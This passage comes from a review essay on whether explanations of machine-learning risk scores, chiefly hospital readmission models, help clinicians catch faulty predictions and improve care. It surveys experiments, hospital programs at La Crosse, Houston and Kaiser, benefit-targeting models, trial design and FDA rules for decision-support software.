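He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, left their software's advice unchanged but falsified the explanation. The software recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten items that most affected each dose. It produces the lists using a method related to SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of inputs.

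Eight clinicians in China, four of them with one to three years of experience, set doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with a recommended dose, and then with the recommended dose and its explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the improvement from adding the explanation was not. Less experienced clinicians improved most. All eight saw the same patients under the three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

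Without telling the clinicians, the researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases so that facts about the patient appeared with the wrong contributions. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among less experienced clinicians.

This is evidence that clinicians read the explanations, but it isn't clear how they interpreted them. Some may have believed the false reasons and changed a good dose to fit. Others may have noticed that the reasons made no sense and stopped trusting the dose, which would have been sensible even though the dose was sound. Either reaction could have lowered the score that He and colleagues used to measure benefit, which combined accuracy and confidence.

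The way the team built the genuine explanations raises a separate problem. Doctors reviewed early versions, and the team added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation showed that a rise in blood glucose after an insulin cut had lowered the recommended dose. The constrained version showed that the rise had increased the dose. The constraint changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. A similar constraint on explanations of the pneumonia model could hide the asthma rule.

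### Apartment prices and too much information

People might catch more mistakes if they could read the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people saw how the model calculated those prices, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

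The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the odd ratio and priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened when 750 new participants did the task with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

These people did understand the model. Those who saw a version with only two inputs were the best at guessing its predictions. But the researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted them from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and those who saw the weights were no longer at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their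 estimates improved, and among them, those who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse.

A discharge doctor knows far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so the effect may differ in size for doctors. The same cause could still be present on a ward, where screens are already full of numbers. Ten attributions beside a readmission score could distract a doctor from the one odd fact in the chart that should make them doubt the score.

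### Tests with ordinary mistakes

Other researchers have measured whether explanations improve decisions when a model has no planted fault and makes its usual mix of right and wrong predictions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these studies to readmission because its models used tabular data instead of images. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, mostly of financial risks such as fraud and credit. They saw a risk score either alone or with a bar chart of Shapley values. The Shapley values were calculated in one of eight ways, which differ mainly in how the software fills in missing inputs.

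None of the eight versions led to more accurate decisions than the score alone, but explanations made people more confident. Standard computer measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness to the model, poorly predicted which explanations people found clear or useful. A hospital therefore can't use a vendor's faithfulness figure as evidence that an explanation will help its staff.

Small studies with medical images had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further increase. In an experiment in *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Explanations raised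 their confidence without significantly changing how much they relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, compared factors that affect how well clinicians work with AI. The AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes toward it had more consistent effects than explanations did.

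### Judging one score or auditing a model

In all these experiments, people judged one case at a time, as a doctor does with a patient. An analyst auditing a model can look at thousands of explanations together, rerun the model and fetch more data. The same explanation method can therefore help someone find a spurious predictor during an audit even if they would miss it in a single case.

Suppose a readmission model gives lower scores to patients who live more than an hour away, because the training data omit their readmissions to hospitals closer to home. The average risk is 9%. For one patient, earlier admissions add 6 percentage points, low sodium adds 3 and distance subtracts 6, for a score of 12%. Her real risk is 18%. The doctor sees an accurate list of these contributions, ending with "distance from hospital: −6", and has perhaps a minute to question why living far away would lower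 a patient's risk.

The doctor won't discover the error through experience either. If 50 patients like her go home in a year, nine are readmitted, three of them to other hospitals. The doctor learns of only six, which matches the predicted risk of 12%.

An analyst could plot the distance attribution for 20,000 patients, see that it falls steadily with every extra mile, and ask why. Records from the neighboring hospitals could then confirm that the distant patients were being readmitted there. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) also suggests comparing the main contributors to correct predictions with the main contributors to incorrect ones, but warns that the two sets may overlap. In this example, that comparison would also need the outside records.

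### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closest to testing the auditor's task. They trained image models to rely on irrelevant features of the images. For one model, a hospital's tag appeared on the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model could use the tag to estimate bone age. Other models relied on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

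Attributions usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but otherwise gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model. An auditor would therefore have to examine X-rays with the tag, which is hard to do without already suspecting it. Attributions also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, so they could raise false alarms. They were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

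The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. They tested three explanation methods: SmoothGrad, an attribution method; influence functions, which show the training images that most affected a prediction; and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as "stripes". The table gives the median answers.

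| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants who had not been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model. That is a fair summary for anyone deciding whether to install the model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have raised some doubt. That could be enough in a real audit if it prompted further tests, which these participants could not run.

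*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may still reveal unknown spurious signals. It measures how much explanations of faulty models differ from explanations of sound ones. This can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a hospital that has bought a single model usually has no sound version to compare it with.

### Faults that audits have found

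Auditors have clearly identified spurious predictors in some models built on patient records. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients from many unscreened inputs. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The visit probably reflected that staff and family already expected the patient to die, and the prediction could go wrong if the hospital changed how it arranged such visits.

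Burns, Cushing and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting long-term condition management*, recommend making this kind of review routine. Their model, developed for the health service in Glasgow, predicts whether people with COPD will return to hospital within 90 days. In the process they describe, data scientists and clinicians both study how a model works, and clinicians judge whether its outputs are biologically plausible. Clinicians may also know why data are missing, which matters because a model can infer from a missing blood test where a patient was treated.

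Reviewers have also found faults by reading models directly, as when the German intensive care team noticed that its hospital had changed a blood-clotting test. Even Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on this kind of reading. They could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with three bathrooms, expecting the model to make a mistake. Showing participants the same weights made it harder for them to correct that mistake.

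These cases show that audits can work, but not how often. Teams publish the faults they found but can't count the ones they missed, and none of the teams compared reviewers who had explanations with reviewers who didn't. Explanations can also mislead the auditor. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* applies SHAP to an interpretable model that predicts readmission or death within 30 days. The paper compares SHAP's explanation with how the model is known to work and concludes that the explanation is misleading.

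*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers mostly use explanations to inspect finished models and rarely to stop a model from learning a spurious signal. Models that read clinical notes may learn from text that gives away the outcome, such as a sentence about a stay that staff have already booked.

### Why clinicians miss faults

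One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion too readily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, estimates that it occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure. It did seem to make the bias more severe, because people in a hurry moved closer to the AI's wrong answer. Discharge rounds are also rushed, and checking an explanation takes time.

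Clinicians also tend to judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts partly because they matched the staff's experience. One said of the top input, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) said a plausible explanation would make them rethink a decision.

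Showing clinicians explanations is a reasonable way to catch an absurd predictor, such as a hospital tag. It works badly for predictors that sound medically sensible, such as few recent emergency visits or, for pneumonia, old age, because clinicians can think of a medical reason for almost any input.

Some clinicians have had no training in reading these charts. One participant in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though most participants found the chart intuitive after a short explanation. Clinicians also need to know about the misleading patterns a model can pick up from a hospital's records, which a lesson on Shapley values would not teach them.

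Feedback from patients' outcomes may help less than one would hope. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The task was simpler than real practice, since the physicians only chose whether to give a treatment, and they may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI.

### Better displays, training and withheld predictions

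People who favor explanations can fairly reply that these experiments tested poor displays on untrained users. Their best evidence is the apartment study, in which a warning about the unusual case removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Hospital software could also flag patients unlike those in the training data. That would help with unusual patients, but not with a spurious predictor that affects ordinary ones, such as everyone who lives far away.

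Another easy change is to ask doctors to estimate the risk before they see the score. Estimating first removed the same disadvantage in the apartment study, and mock jurors were more lenient toward radiologists who had first read a scan without the AI's result. A doctor who has already written "high risk, no help at home" has a reason to question a low-risk score.

The evidence on training is mixed. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence, so the extremely familiar clinicians may have been rejecting good advice along with bad. Training would have to teach clinicians to tell good advice from bad, not just to be more skeptical.

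Software could also show how uncertain a prediction is, or hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (2026) recommends pairing SHAP charts with training and information about uncertainty, but does not test this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested hiding predictions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine states to choose treatments for respiratory failure. When the model was wrong, some clinicians saw its prediction and others saw a message that the model "defers to you".

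| Clinician's situation | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The last two columns show error rates among patients who needed a treatment and among those who did not. Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal but did not reduce missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments increased mainly among people who had not used such tools in practice. This gives some support for training, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

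The test was also easier than clinical use, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas working software would have to guess. On a discharge list, a blank in place of a risk score might lead staff to skip a patient who needed a call.

### From X-rays to readmission scores

The strongest trial with clinicians used heat maps on X-rays. An attribution list for a readmission model names its inputs, which should help because a doctor doesn't have to infer "distance from hospital" from a patch of color. But the antidepressant, insulin and fraud studies all used named facts, and none showed that explanations helped people recognize wrong advice, so heat maps are unlikely to be the whole problem.

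In other ways, spurious predictors are harder to notice in readmission models. A clinician who doubts a prediction of pneumonia can check the X-ray again and decide that the lungs are clear, but nobody can look at a patient on the day of discharge and see that a 12% risk should be 18%. The spurious predictors are also less conspicuous than a hospital tag, because distance, past visits and missing tests all have some plausible connection to health. However, doctors on a ward know their patients and can question them, unlike people reading case descriptions. The doctors could therefore notice an error in one patient's score, but they would seldom discover that the same error affects hundreds of others.

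No published trial appears to have given clinicians readmission scores with a planted fault. In a related study, *The Price of Explainability in Machine Learning Models for 100-Day Readmission Prediction*, clinicians judged whether the inputs that SHAP ranked highest for heart failure patients made sense as warning signs. Their judgments measure how plausible the explanations are, and plausibility is the quality most likely to hide a spurious predictor that looks sensible.

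A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could train one model on readmissions to a single hospital and another on readmissions to any hospital in the region, then ask discharge teams to choose which past patients should get a follow-up call. Some teams would see only the scores, and others would also see attributions. The researchers would know which patients had been readmitted anywhere, so they could count how many of those living far from the hospital each team had failed to choose.

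## Whether an explained score changes care and readmissions

Even if explanations rarely expose a bad predictor, they might help staff respond to an accurate score. A case manager who sees a score of 30 in red with the note "no appointment booked" knows one thing to do next. If she saw only the score, she would have to go back to the chart. If this help matters, it should affect what staff do and, eventually, how many patients are readmitted.

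### Reasons and recommendations in Wisconsin

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot at a hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, that gave staff scores, reasons and suggested actions together. From November 2018 to April 2019, a commercial tool scored every patient on the general wards. Early each morning it produced a report on each high-risk patient, with the factors behind the risk and suggestions from a menu of 26, such as a referral to a dietitian or a plan for monitoring weight.

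Staff put a purple dot beside these patients' names on the ward whiteboard and discussed the suggestions at a daily meeting. Discharge planners also went over them with the doctors every day, and outpatient care coordinators joined another meeting.

La Crosse's 30-day readmission rate, which excluded planned returns such as chemotherapy, was 8.1% during the pilot, down from 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. At three similar hospitals without the tool, the rate fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Subtracting that half-point leaves a reduction of 2.8 points, about a quarter of La Crosse's original rate. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this result but no confidence interval. If each period had about 2,460 stays, the number the tool assessed during the pilot, the 95% confidence interval for La Crosse's 3.3-point fall would be about 1.6 to 5.0 points. Some of the fall may have been a return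 to normal, because La Crosse's rate started well above those of the other hospitals.

The results by risk group are weaker evidence than they seem. Readmissions fell from 43% to 34% among high-risk patients and did not fall among the rest, as one would expect if the extra help worked. But the published accuracy figures imply that the tool would have flagged about 17% of patients before the pilot, and it flagged 25% during the pilot. Flagging more people adds patients at lower risk, which lowers the group's readmission rate even if nobody helps them. The readmission rates are also inconsistent, since 34% of the 611 high-risk stays and 6.1% of the other 1,849 make about 320 readmissions, or 13% of all stays, rather than the reported 8.1%.

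Even if the whole reduction was real, the study's design can't show which part of the package caused it. Staff complained that the suggestions were often inappropriate and that very different patients got the same ones. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suspect that the tool helped mainly by picking out patients for the team to discuss, in which case a purple dot alone might have worked as well. They don't report what staff thought of the risk factors. Northwell Health in New York also combined reasons with recommended outreach and reported a 23.6% fall in readmissions, according to Healthcare IT News' *Northwell Health uses machine learning to reduce readmissions by nearly 24%*.

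### Scores that trigger a set plan

Other hospitals have reported similar reductions after using a score mainly to decide who gets extra help. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* (2022) describes a phone app for patients with COPD at Houston Methodist Hospital. A neural network with four inputs gave staff a percentile rank for each patient, and this score determined the patient's care. The readmission rate fell from 8.6% (73 of 847 stays) to 6.2% (111 of 1,778). The review *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (2025) reports that the rate fell by 48% in the high-risk group and hardly changed in the low-risk group. The study had no comparison hospital, and its second period ended in July 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people away from hospitals.

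Ng Teng Fong General Hospital in Singapore added prompts that marked high-risk patients in its electronic records. In an account published by HIMSS (2022), a health technology association, the hospital credits the score and the targeted help for a fall in readmissions between 2017 and 2020, but this account also lacks a control group.

Much stronger evidence comes from the Transitions Program at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021) studied the program in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*. On the morning of discharge, a logistic regression with five inputs estimates each patient's risk of readmission or death. If the risk is 25% or higher, a case manager phones the patient within 48 hours to go through the discharge instructions, arranges an early visit to a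 primary care doctor, and keeps calling for a month. Patients at 45% or higher are supposed to get more calls, and the schedule depends on the level of risk regardless of the reasons for it.

The table compares the four programs. Intervals are 95%, and those for Houston come from the published counts.

| Program | What staff received | What they did | Change in 30-day readmissions | Compared with |
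|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Crosse | Risk category, contributing factors, suggestions | Daily team discussions | 11.4% to 8.1%; −2.8 points after subtracting the change elsewhere | The year before, and three other hospitals |
| Houston | Percentile rank | Care set by the score | 8.6% to 6.2%; −2.4 points (−4.6 to −0.2) | The two years before |
| Singapore | Prompts marking high-risk patients | Targeted help | 15.0% to 12.0% (no interval given) | Nearly three years earlier |
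| Kaiser | Patients assigned by risk | Calls on a fixed schedule | −2.5 points (−3.1 to −2.0), from 26.9% | Earlier years, and lower-risk patients |

Kaiser's reduction was about 9% of the starting rate, compared with 20% to 28% elsewhere. Kaiser's study had the most careful design and the smallest relative effect, although its figure covers only patients above the cutoff. The one program in the table known to have shown reasons did not clearly do better than the others, but the hospitals differ too much for this comparison to settle whether showing reasons helps.

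Kaiser's design can at least separate the effect of the score from that of the added care. Every patient had a score, but the program automatically enrolled only those scoring 25% or above. Patients scoring 24% and 26% are nearly alike, so a sudden drop in readmissions at the cutoff is probably due to the program. The drop estimated with this method, called a *regression discontinuity*, was 2.7 percentage points (2.2 to 3.2).

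Only 36% of the assigned patients whose calls Kaiser tracked enrolled. If the enrolled patients account for the whole effect, their risk fell by about 7 points, which seems like a lot for five or six phone contacts. Patients who never enrolled may have benefited too, since a case manager was supposed to meet them before they left the hospital.

Results elsewhere vary. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which post-discharge decision support based on electronic records lowered readmissions by about 17%. It also cites a randomized trial of telehealth support for people with advanced cancer, in which 27.7% of one group and 29.2% of the other returned to the hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

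### An alert that ward staff never saw

Kaiser went further with its Advance Alert Monitor, which hides even the score from ward staff. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated it in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, the system alerts a specially trained nurse working remotely.

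The remote nurse reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who does a structured assessment and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the steps. Kaiser had shown scores on dashboards at two pilot hospitals, but hid them afterward so that clinicians would not tire of alerts and ignore them.

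Nineteen hospitals adopted the system at different times. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the alert threshold at a hospital that had not yet switched the system on. In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of crossing the threshold, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). At 30 days, 66.3% of patients with the system were alive, out of hospital and not readmitted, compared with 62.5% without it.

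Kaiser did not randomize the hospitals or patients, and the researchers could not identify which changes in treatment saved lives. They also could not rule out a general change in hospital culture as the explanation. Mortality barely changed among patients who never crossed the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which makes that explanation less likely unless the culture change mainly helped the sickest patients. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomized trial of another automated alert that found shorter stays but no fewer deaths.

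They also cite a hospital study of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, which is easy to follow because it adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Frontline nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions fell. The two systems differed in much more than how easy they were to understand, but the contrast shows that staff can ignore a score they understand and respond well to one they never see.

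### What a protocol can replace

A protocol specifies who should act, when and how. Nurses who used Singapore's CARES-ML surgery model were unclear about this. Stanford Hospital gave staff such instructions while still showing them the alert. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), when a patient's score reaches 65 out of 100, the system messages the patient's nurse and doctor, telling them to meet and work through a checklist.

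Kaiser's staff still need reasons, but they get them from the patient instead of the model. The remote nurse reads the chart, and the rapid-response nurse examines the patient. In the discharge program, a case manager, who can bring in a pharmacist, asks whether the patient understands the instructions. That conversation could uncover a problem like the doubled water pill. A good protocol can probably provide most of the help in choosing an action that people hope to get from an explanation.

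If the model underestimates the risk of patients who live far away, a strict protocol will leave them out every time. Showing explanations only for flagged patients would not help, because staff would never see explanations for the patients the model missed.

Protocols also cost money. Kaiser shares its remote nurses among 21 hospitals, and its rapid-response nurses work around the clock without regular patients. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals could not staff a protocol this way. A short explanation might be more useful in a small hospital, where one busy case manager has to read the chart and then choose and arrange the help.

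### Why the riskiest patients may not benefit most

Both explanations and protocols usually start from risk, but the patients most likely to return may not be the ones a hospital can help most. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two patients in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*. A program would lower one patient's risk of readmission by 10 percentage points, from 60%, and the other's by 20 points, from 30%. The first might have end-stage heart failure, for example, while the second might have just started insulin and be unsure of the dose.

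| Patient | Risk without the program | Risk with the program | Readmissions prevented per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-stage heart failure | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| New to insulin | 30% | 10% | 20 |

If a hospital with room for one more patient ranked by risk, it would choose the first patient and prevent half as many readmissions as it could. An explanation of that patient's 60% risk might correctly list earlier admissions and poor kidney function. It would not show that the program would lower the risk to 50%, because the model predicts only the risk without the program.

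Ranking patients by risk can make sense if the program helps higher-risk patients more. If it cut everyone's risk by a tenth, for example, a 60% risk would fall by 6 percentage points and a 30% risk by only 3. Hospitals that target the highest scores are in effect assuming something like this. An early analysis at Kaiser suggested the opposite, that the program worked somewhat less well for patients at higher risk.

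The usual outcome data don't help a model distinguish preventable readmissions from others. Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026) note in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* that official readmission rates don't show which unplanned returns were preventable. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), who built a discharge model in Taiwan, caution in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that ranking patients by risk does not identify who will benefit from a particular intervention.

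### Models that estimate benefit

A benefit model estimates

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the program and Y(0) the outcome without it, each counted as 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. E means the average over patients with characteristics x. For patients like the one new to insulin, τ is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. Each real patient either gets the program or doesn't, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

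Marafino and colleagues used a *causal forest*, a variant of the random forest. Each tree splits patients into groups so that the program's estimated effect differs as much as possible between them, whereas an ordinary random forest chooses splits that predict the outcome well. The effect in each group is estimated by comparing its treated and untreated patients. If 30 of 200 treated patients are readmitted and 44 of 200 untreated ones are, the estimated effect is 15% − 22%, or −7 percentage points. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real differences, the method uses one set of patients to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects.

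Using 1.5 million Kaiser stays, the researchers estimated that choosing patients by expected benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year as choosing them by risk. Like any causal analysis of hospital records, this one needs comparable treated and untreated patients in every group. But patients below the 25% cutoff had normally received only usual care, so the estimates for them depended heavily on extrapolation.

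Kaiser then tested the idea on low-risk patients whom a benefit model had identified as likely to respond. In 2022, 19 hospitals randomized 9,959 of these patients to usual care or the Transitions Program (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025). Within 30 days, 7.7% of the program group and 8.2% of the usual care group were readmitted. The risk ratio was 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 1.07, so the program may have prevented up to about a sixth of readmissions or slightly increased them. Case managers could override the assignments, which made an effect harder to detect.

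The ratio of observed to expected readmissions also fell significantly around the start of the trial and stayed low. That fall is weak evidence for the program, because half of the randomized patients got usual care and did almost as well. The trial didn't compare the two ways of choosing patients, since everyone in it had a low risk and a high predicted benefit.

In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State who were in the top 30% for predicted risk of emergency visits or hospital stays. One group of clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, and another switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. Outreach staff got the ranked lists without knowing which method had produced them or why any patient was near the top.

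The two methods shared only 20.4% of patients in the top third of the list. Two physicians who reviewed the choices found that the benefit ranking favored people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses, denied prescriptions and recent problems such as losing reliable access to food. After the switch, those clinics had 92.4 (72.0 to 113.0) fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the 187.5 expected, a reduction of about half.

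That effect is too large to accept easily. Patients who worked with the care team had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000, but they were only 31% of patients, so they can account for about 64 of the 92. The rest would have to come from people the team never engaged. This suggests that the clinics, which were not randomized, differed in some other way. All but one of the researchers also worked for Waymark, the company that provided the care and may profit from the algorithm.

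Better targeting also can't improve outcomes if the help patients get doesn't work. *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (2025), a randomized trial with 93,379 patients, found that phone calls from nurses had no detectable effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or costs.

A hospital could explain a benefit score with the same methods it uses for a risk score. "Prescription denied" as a reason to expect benefit would be more useful to a case manager than "nineteen admissions" as a reason to expect a return. But a causal forest is also a black box, and its scores are harder to check than risk scores because a hospital can see whether a patient came back but not whether a call changed that outcome.

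### A trial that randomizes the explanation

To test whether explanations help, a trial would have to give all discharge teams the same model, cutoff, staff hours and options for helping patients, then randomly choose which teams also see the reasons for each score. Randomizing teams is better than randomizing patients, because a nurse who learns from one patient's explanation may apply the lesson to a patient in the group without explanations.

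Some teams that aren't given reasons could instead see a general sentence about the model, about as long as a reason, like the placebo in the antidepressant experiment. This would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of having more to read. The trial could also assign half the teams in each group to a fixed protocol and let the others choose what to do. If explanations prevented readmissions only where staff chose freely, the protocol would be serving the same purpose as the explanations. Another group with scores but no extra help would show whether the help works.

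Researchers should record what staff did for each patient, as well as deaths and readmissions to any hospital. If teams given explanations booked more appointments but readmissions stayed the same, the explanations would have changed care, but the appointments would have been ineffective or gone to the wrong patients. If neither care nor readmissions changed, staff probably gained nothing from the explanations.

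The trial would need to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of flagged patients in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' readmission rates. Detecting a fall from 25% to 23% would take about 7,100 patients per group. But Kaiser's entire program lowered readmissions by only 2.5 points, so an explanation alone would probably do less. A fall from 25% to 24% would take about 29,000 per group, and more if researchers randomized by team, because patients of the same team tend to have similar outcomes. Kaiser assigned 80,424 discharges to its program in three years, so a health system of that size could run the two-group version.

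## What the law requires of a risk score

No US or EU law requires a hospital to show that explanations help before it gives staff a readmission score. Several laws do require information about such scores. Some require a reason for an individual patient's score or for the decision based on it, such as "nineteen admissions last year". Others require a description of the model that is the same for every patient, such as whose records the developers trained it on and how accurate it is, and a few require neither.

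### The American test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a program is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
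2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion is the closest US device law comes to requiring explainable scores, but it applies only to developers who want this exemption. A developer can still sell a model whose scores nobody can explain if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which may include review before sale.

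FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, issued on January 29, replaces those from 2022 and January 6, 2026. It is guidance, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, users and patients. It should also identify the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them and why they are relevant. The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the method, training data and validation results so that clinicians can judge whether the model suits their patients.

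Besides this information about the model, the FDA recommends showing relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs. A line such as "no hemoglobin result during this stay" would fit that recommendation without showing how much any input raised the score. The agency adds that clinicians would understand the software's recommendation better if they could see how its logic was applied to the patient, but it does not specifically ask for attributions.

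It is unclear whether a black box like the Baltimore score could pass. The FDA wants the same information however complex or secret the software is, and it lists machine learning among the methods a developer might summarize, so it evidently doesn't rule such models out. But the statute refers to the basis for the recommendation, and a summary of how developers trained a network with 382 inputs would not show a doctor why this patient scored 30%. The law firm Covington wrote of the January 6 version that the FDA had not directly addressed how AI products could meet the criteria.

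In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects automation bias to be worse when people have to act quickly. The 2022 version of the guidance placed this exclusion under the third criterion. According to Covington, neither that version nor the January 6 version made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

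### Applying the test at discharge

Most inputs to a readmission score are single laboratory results, diagnoses and counts of earlier stays, which the FDA generally treats as medical information. Epic's model at Duke considered whether anyone had ordered an electrocardiogram but did not use the tracing. A model that analyzed the tracing or a chest X-ray would fail the first criterion.

Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between them. Its examples of software that can qualify for the exemption include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests. A readmission model that uses each morning's sodium result can therefore probably qualify, while one that reads a continuous feed from a bedside monitor probably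 can't.

The second criterion could exclude some unusual inputs. If clinicians don't normally discuss a piece of information, the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support its relevance to care. Earlier admissions would easily qualify as a predictor of readmission, but a negative cocaine test might not, even if it improved the model's AUC. A developer who lets software choose among thousands of columns may end up with several such inputs.

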